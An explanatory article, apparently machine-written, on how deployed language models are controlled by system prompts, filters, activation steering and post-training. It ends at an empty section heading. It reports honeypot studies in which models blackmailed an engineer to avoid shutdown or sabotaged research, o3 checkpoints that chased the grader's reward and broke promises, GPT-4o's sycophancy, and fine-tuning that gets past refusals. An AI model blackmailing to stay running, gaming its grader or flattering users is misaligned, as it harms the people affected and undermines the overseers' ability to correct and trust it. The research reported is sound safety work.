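# Controlling deployed AI models at runtime or through training

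## How a deployed assistant is built and where its behavior can be set

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text before it. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of a language model and the ordinary software around it. An organization that wants its assistant to behave in a certain way, such as declining some kinds of request, can do this in two ways. It can train the model, which changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. It can also add runtime controls, which leave the weights unchanged and act each time a person uses the assistant. These include standing instructions that the software places before the user's message, filters that screen requests and answers, and direct changes to the model's calculations while it runs.

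A customer who gets a polite refusal usually cannot tell whether it comes from the model's weights or from a line of text that an employee added that morning. The line of text stops working as soon as someone deletes it, but a refusal that comes from training remains in every unaltered copy of the weights.

One example is a bank that wants its assistant to avoid conversations about investment advice. It comes from *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, a documentation page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

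### Developer, host, deployer and user

The developer trains the model. The host runs it on its servers. The deployer, in this case the bank, builds a product on it, and the user types the questions. One company can fill several of these roles: OpenAI trains its models and also runs them for paying customers. (OpenAI's own documents use "developer" for a company like the bank, which causes some confusion.)

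OpenAI sets out how the parties should share control in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains models to respect them. Companies that build on the models direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits that OpenAI and those companies set.

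Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and run the models. The bank could host such an open-weight model itself. The bank, or anyone else, could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, warns that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access.

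### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant whether to move some savings into gold. The bank's software puts a system prompt in front of the question, containing standing instructions that the customer usually does not see. It may also add earlier messages or documents from the bank's database, such as a list of fees. Markers separate the pieces and label each with a role. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight models, to resolve conflicts by ranking the roles in its chat format: system messages first, then developer messages, then user messages, with the model's own earlier messages and tool output last. The bank supplies its instructions at runtime, but the model gives them priority over the customer's message because of its trained weights.

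An input filter may check the request before the model answers it. The filter is a separate classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, and it often has its own trained weights. If it flags the question about gold, the software can return a fixed message instead of an answer, or send the question to a different and usually less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback. A harmless question that the filter flags is a false positive.

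The model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, gpt-oss-120b has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens. It turns each token in the text into a list of 2,880 numbers and sends the lists through 36 layers in sequence. Each layer uses its weights to mix in information from earlier tokens and update the numbers, which are called activations. The activations change with every text and are discarded after use, whereas the weights stay the same for every customer. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

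The weights are a large file. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights and uses about 5.1 billion of them for any one token. OpenAI stores most of them at 4.25 bits each, so the file takes up 60.8 GiB and fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. At 16 bits per weight, a common precision, it would take up about 218 GiB. Storing weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run is called quantization. It changes the weights slightly, and a host that has the weights can do it without the developer's involvement.

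At the end of the forward pass the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Software converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which the deployer or host sets. Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of opening the answer about gold: "Yes" with a logit of 2, and "I" (as in "I can't advise on that") with a logit of 1. At a temperature of 1, "Yes" has a probability of 73%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises it to 88%. If the software instead leaves the temperature at 1 and subtracts 3 from the logit of "Yes", the probability falls to 12% without any change to the weights. Interventions like this on token probabilities or on the activations between layers are forms of steering.

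The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. The model runs again to produce the next token, so an answer of a hundred tokens takes about a hundred runs.

An output filter can check the answer before the customer receives it. This is useful because an innocent question, such as what people do with a yearly bonus, can draw a recommendation to buy shares. AWS lets a deployer switch on the checks for requests and answers separately, and choose for each whether to block the text or only report the match.

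| Point in the path | What can set behavior there | Where it is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling the text | System prompt, retrieved documents | Configuration and databases of the deployer or host |
| Checking the request | Input filter, fallback | A separate classifier and its settings |
| Forward pass | Training and fine-tuning | The model's weights |
| Forward pass | Steering of activations | A list of numbers outside the weights |
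| Choosing a token | Temperature, changes to logits | Settings of the software that runs the model |
| Checking the answer | Output filter | A separate classifier and its settings |

### The model and the deployed system

Only the entry for training and fine-tuning concerns the model in the strict sense. The deployed system is the weights plus every runtime control between them and the user. People often confuse the model with the system, including in laws and standards. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found no clear, consistent definition of either term.

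They count a component of the system as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters, their word for weights. They also include the architecture, which specifies how the calculation uses those numbers, because weights cannot produce anything without it. Under this definition, the system prompt and the temperature are not part of the model. Neither are activations, despite the common phrase "model activations", because they are temporary results of a calculation. A filter that uses a list of banned words is also excluded, since it has no trained parameters. If a developer trained the filter, it is probably best to regard it as a second model inside the same system. For the bank's purposes, a trained filter is still a runtime control because it doesn't change the weights of the assistant's main model.

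The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between models and systems. Its Recital 97, which Sun and colleagues quote, treats models as essential components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems.

Two disputes they describe show why the boundary matters in practice. In China, a court convicted the makers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because it found that components they had added drew out the behavior. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data OpenAI had used for training, then allowed it back after OpenAI added disclosures. The disclosures changed the product, but whatever the model had learned from the data may have stayed in its weights.

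Developers draw the same distinction in describing their own work. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) limits the Spec to the model and lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers of the product. For its open-weight models, OpenAI published a "model card" rather than a "system card", explaining that other organizations would build the systems. It added that some of those organizations would need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own services. Two products can also use the same weights but behave differently. For example, the two models in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) differ only in their safeguards.

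### One rule in four forms

The bank's rule against investment advice could take any of four forms, and they have surprisingly little in common.

As training data, the rule is a collection of example conversations. In one, a customer asks about gold, and the sample answer explains that the assistant does not recommend investments and offers an appointment with an adviser. Other examples need to show permitted requests that come close to breaking the rule. For instance, a customer asks how much interest a savings account pays, and the sample answer gives the rate. Without such examples, the model may learn to refuse anything that mentions money. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in many small steps to make the sample answers more probable. The rule is then stored as slight changes across a great many weights, and no longer as a sentence. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged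 and put the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights attached to the model. Sun and colleagues count adapters as part of the model.

As a system prompt, the same rule might read: "Do not recommend or compare investments. If a customer asks, offer an appointment with an adviser." A bank employee can write that in a minute and change it the next day. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of alignment methods for censorship, ranks system prompts as the most accessible intervention for a provider, requiring negligible computation, but describes the control they give as shallow. A prompt's effect depends on how the model responds to the text, and small differences in wording can change that response.

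A filter needs a description of the topic rather than an instruction. AWS allows a definition of up to 200 characters and up to five sample phrases, such as a question about investing in gold. Its sample definition covers "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about managing funds to generate returns. Read literally, that might include a customer asking which savings account pays the most, which the bank would surely want its assistant to answer. AWS tells deployers not to write exceptions into a definition, so the bank can't just add one for its own accounts. The filter compares texts with the definition and blocks those that match, and the main model never receives the definition.

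A steering vector contains no words. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, describe the general procedure in three steps: choose a concept, compute a direction in the activations that corresponds to it, and add that direction to the activations at certain layers during generation. For the bank, an engineer could run the model on many texts in which an assistant declines to give investment advice and on many in which it gives some, and record the activations at one layer. The difference between the two averages is the steering vector v. When a customer writes, the software replaces the activations h at that layer with

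h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. In a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, v would be a list of 2,880 numbers, a few kilobytes beside a weights file of 60.8 GiB. Setting α to zero restores the original behavior at once. The drawback is that the same activations encode many concepts together, as Ostermann and colleagues caution, so a push away from investment advice may also disturb ordinary answers about loans or savings.

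The bank's choice of controls depends on its access to the model. In *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that prompts and filters treat the model as a closed box, and they consider such controls the easiest to bypass once an attacker adapts. Prompts and filters therefore work even with a model that the bank rents over the internet. Steering the activations requires access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents its model can do it only if the host offers it. A developer can also move a runtime control into the weights by training a model to reproduce the control's effect.

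A product normally uses several of these controls together. The bank might rely on the developer's training for general good conduct, state its own rule in a system prompt, and run a filter to catch what slips through. Anyone who has to depend on the rule, whether the bank itself or the authority that supervises it, then needs to ask four questions about each control:

1. Who can change it? An employee with the right password can rewrite a system prompt, but changing the weights takes a copy of them and a training run.
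2. What does it survive? The host may quantize the model, another company may fine-tune it or copy the weights, and the bank may switch to a different model altogether.
3. Can anyone inspect it? A person with access can read a system prompt from beginning to end. Nobody can read a rule off 116.8 billion numbers in that way.
4. Can an outsider confirm that it is in force? A supervisor who holds a printout of the bank's system prompt still does not know whether the assistant that answered a customer this morning was using it.

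## Behavior put in by training

Of the bank's four options, only training changes the main model's weights. This training comes after pretraining, a much longer stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but doesn't consistently answer questions or decline some of them. Given the customer's question about gold, it might answer or write three more questions in the style of an investment forum. All the training that turns a base model into an assistant is usually called post-training.

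### Examples, rewards and written principles

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of post-training for the models in ChatGPT. The first is supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models. At each step, the training software computes the model's probability for each token of a sample response and adjusts the weights slightly to raise those probabilities.

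The second stage, reinforcement learning, needs no sample answer, only a way of scoring. The model writes responses to a prompt, the reward signals rate them, and an update to the weights makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Some scores come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Others come from a reward model, a separate network that predicts human preferences. To build one, a developer shows raters pairs of answers, records which they prefer, and fits the scores so that

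P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point higher, the reward model predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time. The reward model can then take the raters' place for as many answers as the training requires.

Developers usually combine several signals in training. OpenAI asks whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with its Model Spec, and whether users like them. The relative weight of each signal shapes the model's final behavior.

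Developers can introduce written principles at either stage or before both. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the character and conduct the company wants from Claude. The first is to have a model rewrite sample answers to fit the relevant passage, then train on the rewritten answers. The second is to generate documents that discuss the constitution, or stories about AIs that live up to it, and train the base model on those before training it on any chat examples.

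The documents can change what a model learns from the examples that follow. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then fine-tuned both identically, and the models adopted different values. A set of examples usually fits more than one rule, which is why the bank's refusals about gold could also teach a model to avoid the subject of money.

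### The objective

Without any restraint, reinforcement learning would push a model toward whatever scores highest, including odd answers that exploit flaws in the scoring. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The standard objective is to find the weights θ that make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · E[ log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

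Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer the model writes to it, and E is the average over many such pairs. The first term is the average reward. In the second term, π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with its current weights gives the answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives the same answer. The starting model has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning.

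The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model more often gives answers that the old one would rarely have given. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Raising β keeps the model closer to its starting behavior and gives the reward less influence. Some developers omit the penalty.

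At the exact maximum, the probability of each answer is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model responds to the question about gold in only two ways, recommending it 73% of the time and declining 27%. The developer gives a reward of 1 for declining and 0 for recommending. The share of refusals rises to 50% when β is 1, 73% when β is 0.5, and 98% when β is 0.2. It never reaches 100%, because the reward changes the odds of each answer but doesn't rule any out.

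The formula includes only the reward r, not what the developer intended, so two models that earn the same reward for different reasons count as equally good.

### How far the training carries over

A developer can't train a model on every situation it will meet once deployed, so the value of the training depends on how it generalizes. Kutasov and colleagues studied a failure in which models from several companies sometimes chose seriously harmful actions in fictional scenarios, called honeypots, that earlier Anthropic research had designed to tempt them. In one scenario, the model learns that it faces a shutdown and that the man carrying it out is having an affair, and some models blackmailed him.

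Claude 4 was among the models that did this. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this largely to a gap in its safety training, most of which was ordinary chat with no examples of the model using tools to act on its own. They argue that in situations the safety training didn't cover, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the Claude 4 models, also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

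Researchers first generated thousands of new honeypots similar to the test and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated the answers again with extra instructions in the system prompt, which asked the model to weigh its ethical obligations, and removed those instructions before training. This moved a runtime control into the weights. The assistant acted the same way in the new answers but explained its choice more fully.

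A third dataset looked quite unlike the test. It consisted of ordinary chats in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant replies thoughtfully. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behavior on three honeypots, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misaligned behavior |
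|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots similar to the test, assistant resists | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of honeypots, assistant also reasons about its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewriting to fit the constitution | not stated | 19% |

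On the honeypots, training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of data resembling the test. On Anthropic's automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, training on the data resembling the test did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. After Anthropic trained it on synthetic honeypots, its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on scenarios similar to the test, because doing so removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

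In one experiment, training on a large set of documents and stories also cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. The gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary chat exercises produced a small but significant improvement on the honeypots, even though the model never needed the tools.

OpenAI got a much less encouraging result from a similar idea. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, its researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the right action, a second copy on documents in which the AIs choose the wrong one, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

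On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three copies of the model ranked as expected. In realistic chats, documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about badly behaved AIs had similar effects. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three copies were indistinguishable on average. On one chat test, the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

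The two findings don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's documents explained a constitution and the reasons behind it, while OpenAI's described fictional choices, and OpenAI deliberately left out the safety training that would normally follow. But the findings show that training on documents about good AI behavior doesn't guarantee good behavior.

The best evidence for broad generalization also comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a normal reinforcement learning mix with difficult conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and caution about irreversible harm. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations than a model trained on the normal mix with the same amount of computation, and significantly worse on three. Its average gain across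 all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. In another run, they confined the added conversations to health, and the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests for cheating on code.

The same paper reports that scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation was 0.107, where 1 would mean identical rankings, so a model's good score on one test does little to predict how it will do on another.

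Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often affected only a narrow range of contexts. This is a practitioner's judgment, not an experiment, but it comes from the same company as *Teaching Claude Why* and was written seven months later. Training clearly does generalize, sometimes surprisingly far, but nobody seems able yet to predict from a training set how far its effect will reach.

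### Training that teaches the grader's taste

One cause of poor generalization is the training objective. During reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automated, scores the model's answers. The model can score well by doing what its developer wants, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Both strategies produce the same answers as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

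Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call the second strategy reward-seeking. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and they devised a way to tell the strategies apart. They fine-tune two copies of a model on invented news articles, papers and textbook passages. One copy's documents say that graders reward a certain way of writing a loop in code and that users prefer another way. The other copy's documents say the reverse. The researchers then give both copies the same tasks and compute

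grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the users prefer f)

where f is one of the two styles. If the first copy writes its loops in style f 70% of the time and the second does so 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. Using two opposite sets of documents matters because one set alone might make a model write more loops of a certain kind simply by mentioning them so often. The researchers avoided stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognize that as a test.

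They applied the method to checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at different points in training, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability. The gap in the grader's favor tended to widen as training progressed. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the fuller account of the work, reports a test of honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't finish its task without it. After documents saying that the grader rewards finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. After documents saying the opposite, it did so 9% of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to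 78 percentage points during training.

Those figures may not hold for the o3 that customers used, because the checkpoints had received no safety training. The invented documents also drew attention to honesty in general, which probably explains why both versions made the early checkpoint more honest. But the method passed a sensible check. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained a copy of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests, and that copy's average gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

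A developer who catches a model breaking promises will normally train against it. If the model is reward-seeking, the training may only change what it has learned about the grader in that setting, and it may still be dishonest where it finds no sign of a grader. Good scores on alignment tests would not rule this out, because a test also has a grader.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A flawed reward can also affect a deployed model's behavior without the model deliberately trying to please a grader. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

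The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, longer post gave the early assessment that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In terms of the objective, r had changed, and training produced answers that scored well on the new r.

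OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the model's sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

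One weakness of the A/B test is that its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward. If training has pushed a model toward answers that earn a thumbs-up, the model will tend to score well on a test that counts them.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the early signs for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

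Rolling back the model was faster than training a better version because OpenAI only had to switch back to weights it already had. On May 2, a week after the release, ChatGPT was still using the old version while the company worked on lasting improvements.

### What a deployer can expect from trained-in behavior

The main advantage of training a rule into a model's weights is that the rule works without any other component. Every copy of the model carries the rule, unless further fine-tuning erodes it, and no employee can forget to switch it on. The rule also adds no computation when a customer asks a question. A system prompt gives the model more text to process with every request, and a filter requires running a second program, whereas the computation for training happens almost entirely before deployment.

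Bad behavior put in by training is also copied along with the model's weights. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update because the model ran on its own servers. If the model had been open-weight, OpenAI could not have withdrawn the update from people who had already downloaded it.

Training a model to follow a rule also only makes violations less likely. A failure rate of 1% would be an excellent result on Kutasov and colleagues' honeypots, but a model with that rate would still be expected to fail about 100 times in 10,000 comparable situations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's evaluations of this kind, but Kutasov and colleagues say this result describes the current tests and doesn't guarantee safety in every situation. A contract or regulation overstates what training can do if it relies on training to say that a model "will not" do something. Giving the failure rate on a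 specified set of tests would be more honest, although that rate is weak evidence about requests unlike those in the tests.

Revising the rule is slow, though not always because of computing time. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training fixes for ten known problems, including sycophancy and deception. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained against, in longer audits, and on larger models.

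However, researchers could already measure these failures. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so a quick training method would not have helped it notice the problem. It would also have had to check that the repaired GPT-4o still did everything else properly. When a fault needs an immediate fix, developers will probably still change the system prompt first and then train the model for a lasting repair.

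Training is a poor tool for rules that should differ between customers. One set of weights may serve a bank, a school and a novelist at the same time. OpenAI said in its first post that no single default could suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week, and it promised a choice of personalities and more ways for users to adjust the model's behavior. A developer could train a separate version or adapter for the bank, but someone would then have to test and maintain it. It makes more sense to train in what every customer needs and put the bank's own policy somewhere the bank can edit it.

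Nobody can find the rule by reading the model's weights, so the bank's supervisor has to look elsewhere. Published principles describe what the developer wanted, which may not match what training produced. For example, the Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o. Asking the model about its rules is also unreliable. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on the constitution and found that the models answered differently depending on whether a question asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

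## System prompts

If the bank puts its rule against investment advice in a system prompt, the model receives the rule only as text, and how reliably it follows the rule depends on training that the bank had no part in.

### How a system prompt takes effect

A language model processes the system prompt, the customer's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, using the same weights. Ordinary banking software, by contrast, checks whether a customer has permission before it displays an account balance, and the wording of the request does not affect that check. A language model has no separate check of this kind. The bank's instruction "Do not recommend investments" and the customer's request "Just tell me what to buy" both affect the output only by changing the model's activations.

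The markers that label each piece of text with a role are also tokens, and the model learns what they mean in post-training. Without that training, a base model might treat a bank's system prompt as the first page of a staff manual and continue with the second page. In post-training, the developer uses conversations in which instructions from different sources conflict, and trains the model to favor answers that follow the source with more authority. The model therefore follows a system prompt because it was trained to, and this behavior can fail in the same ways as other trained behaviors.

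This also means that the bank can move to another model, copy its prompt across word for word, and get different behavior.

### Who outranks whom

OpenAI calls its ranking of instructions the chain of command. In its March 2026 account of the Model Spec, OpenAI explained that every policy in the Spec and every instruction in a conversation has an authority level. When two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. In OpenAI's terms, the bank is a developer, so what most people would call its system prompt ranks at the developer level.

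| Level | Where it comes from | What can override it | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root and system | OpenAI | Nothing from developers or users | No help with building a bomb |
| Developer | The deployer's instructions | OpenAI's hard rules | No investment advice |
| User | The user's requests, and defaults such as objectivity | Higher levels; for the defaults, also an explicit request | An impartial account of the bank's fees |
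| Guideline | Defaults such as tone | Any instruction, even an implied one | A formal style |

The difference between the two kinds of default matters for sycophancy. The model can reply casually to a customer who writes casually, but it should not take a customer's obvious excitement about gold as a request for a one-sided case in gold's favor. Newsroom America reports that under the October 2026 version of the Spec, users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer such a wish from what it thinks they want to hear.

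That revision reorganized the Spec around five values but mostly kept the ranking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and judged the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged", with the Spec still the only source of root-level instructions. The rule on controlling and communicating side effects moved from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Under the new text, the model also must not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden action. If the bank tells an agent not to transfer money, the agent should not ask a second agent to do it.

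Many cases aren't clearly covered by any instruction. Suppose a customer asks what share of people her age own stocks. The answer isn't a recommendation, but it could have the same effect. Under the revised Spec, the model should consider what whoever wrote an instruction would want and seek clarification where needed, but it should not treat its prediction of what someone will decide as a decision already made.

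Anthropic's constitution, as published in January 2026, ranks the senders of messages more than the messages themselves. Claude should trust Anthropic, "operators" (companies such as the bank) and users, in roughly that order. It should treat an operator's instructions much as an employee would treat a reasonably trusted manager's, and follow them without demanding reasons if a legitimate business could plausibly have some. The order is not strict, because users have some protections that an operator cannot remove. The bank may forbid Claude to discuss investments, but Claude should still tell the customer that it can't help with them, so that she can ask elsewhere. The bank also cannot have Claude deny being an AI to a customer who sincerely wants to know.

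Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as a document about character, and thinks the October revision, if anything, widened the difference. A compliance department would probably find the Spec's levels easier to work with. Both documents describe intended behavior, so the bank needs to know how often models actually follow a system prompt. OpenAI usually writes the Spec for behavior up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that those models fall short.

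### How often models comply

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) examined a GPT-4o assistant that helped people reflect on their careers. In an earlier randomized trial, people who used the assistant ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than people who completed the same program as a written survey. Harari's team coded all 17,930 turns of conversation from the trial's two studies and compared the assistant's conduct with its system prompt.

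The assistant followed the rules in its prompt that are easy to check, such as a cap on reply length. Its prompt also had instructions to avoid flattering people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. A prompt can weaken a trained-in habit of flattery, as OpenAI's emergency patch to GPT-4o did in April 2025, but one sentence of instruction evidently doesn't remove it.

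Harari instead links the worse outcome to repeated questioning. The survey presented each decision once, whereas the assistant asked again when people hesitated, and the people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. This part of the evidence is weaker, since people who already had doubts would also have hesitated more and been asked again more often.

The conflict is more direct when a prompt tells a model to withhold help that the user wants, as the bank's rule does. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark that assigns a model one role, such as medical assistant, and then asks it questions inside and outside that field. With an ordinary system prompt, five open-weight models refused only 18% to 66% of the off-topic questions. They refused 1% to 45% of adversarial versions of such questions.

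These models have 7 to 32 billion weights, and most date from 2024, so the figures probably overstate how often today's leading models would fail. The reason for the failures is still relevant. Post-training rewards models for being helpful, which conflicts with an instruction to turn people away. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted 99% of the questions within its field but refused only 18% of those outside it.

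The wording of a prompt also affects how well a model follows it. Dong and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B the same formatting rules in five phrasings with the same meaning, and its accuracy under strict scoring ranged from 57% to 64%. The bank therefore can't assume that a test of its prompt still applies after someone rewords it, even if the meaning stays the same.

Lapses also add up across rules and across turns. If a model follows each of ten rules in 95% of its answers, and lapses on different rules are independent, it follows all ten in only 60% of answers (0.95 to the tenth power). By the same arithmetic, a model with a 1% chance of breaking a rule in any one turn has about a 40% chance of breaking it at least once in 50 turns. Real lapses are not independent, because a model that has broken a rule once may imitate its own earlier answer, but a good score on single questions can still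 be misleading.

### Turning up the strength of a prompt

A deployer whose prompt is too weak usually rewrites it, perhaps with capital letters. Dong and colleagues propose a numerical control instead. At each step their software runs the model twice on the same conversation, once with the deployer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then combines the two sets of logits:

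z = z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def)

Here z_sys contains the logits under the deployer's prompt, z_def contains those under the default, and α sets the strength. The difference in parentheses is the prompt's contribution. The formula adds an extra α times that difference, so at α = 0 the model behaves as usual.

Suppose the answer about gold could start with "Yes" or with "I" (for "I can't advise on that"). Their logits are 3 and 0 under the default prompt, and 2 and 1 under the bank's prompt. The bank's prompt lowers "Yes" by 1 and raises "I" by 1, but "I" still has a probability of only 27%. With α = 1, the logits become 1 and 2, and the probability of "I" rises to 73%. With α = 2, it is 95%.

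This technique, a form of contrastive decoding, gave modest gains on IFEval, a benchmark of rules that a program can check, such as length limits. At α = 1, strict accuracy rose in all five models, by 3.1 percentage points on average. Llama-3.1-8B gained 8.5 points and the others between 1 and 3. At α = 2, four of the five scored lower than without amplification. Dong and colleagues suggest that too much amplification disrupts the model's ability to write coherent, well-structured text.

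The effect on off-topic questions was much larger, but it came at a price.

| Model | Accepts questions in its field, α = 0 | α = 1 | Refuses off-topic questions, α = 0 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53% | 36% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 89% | 84% | 33% | 46% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 90% | 80% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99% | 73% | 18% | 61% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 80% | 66% | 50% | 76% |

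In these results, acceptance of legitimate questions fell in every model, although Dong and colleagues write that it stays stable or increases. The bank's assistant would more reliably decline to discuss gold, but it would also turn away more customers with questions about their savings accounts.

They largely avoided this problem by replacing the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behavior, such as an assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. At α = 3, Llama-3.1-8B then refused 63% of off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones. In the other four models, acceptance of legitimate questions rose above its starting level. But those four also became less likely to refuse adversarial questions, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer of the plain off-topic ones as well.

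The method roughly doubles the computation for each answer, and, as with activation steering, a bank that rents its model can use it only if the host offers it. It can also override trained behavior quite thoroughly. When told to imitate a weak student, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of its mathematics problems under an ordinary prompt, but only 11% at α = 2. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the same control to undermine a model's safety training, and they recommend combining the method with filters and access controls.

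### The Grok edit of May 2025

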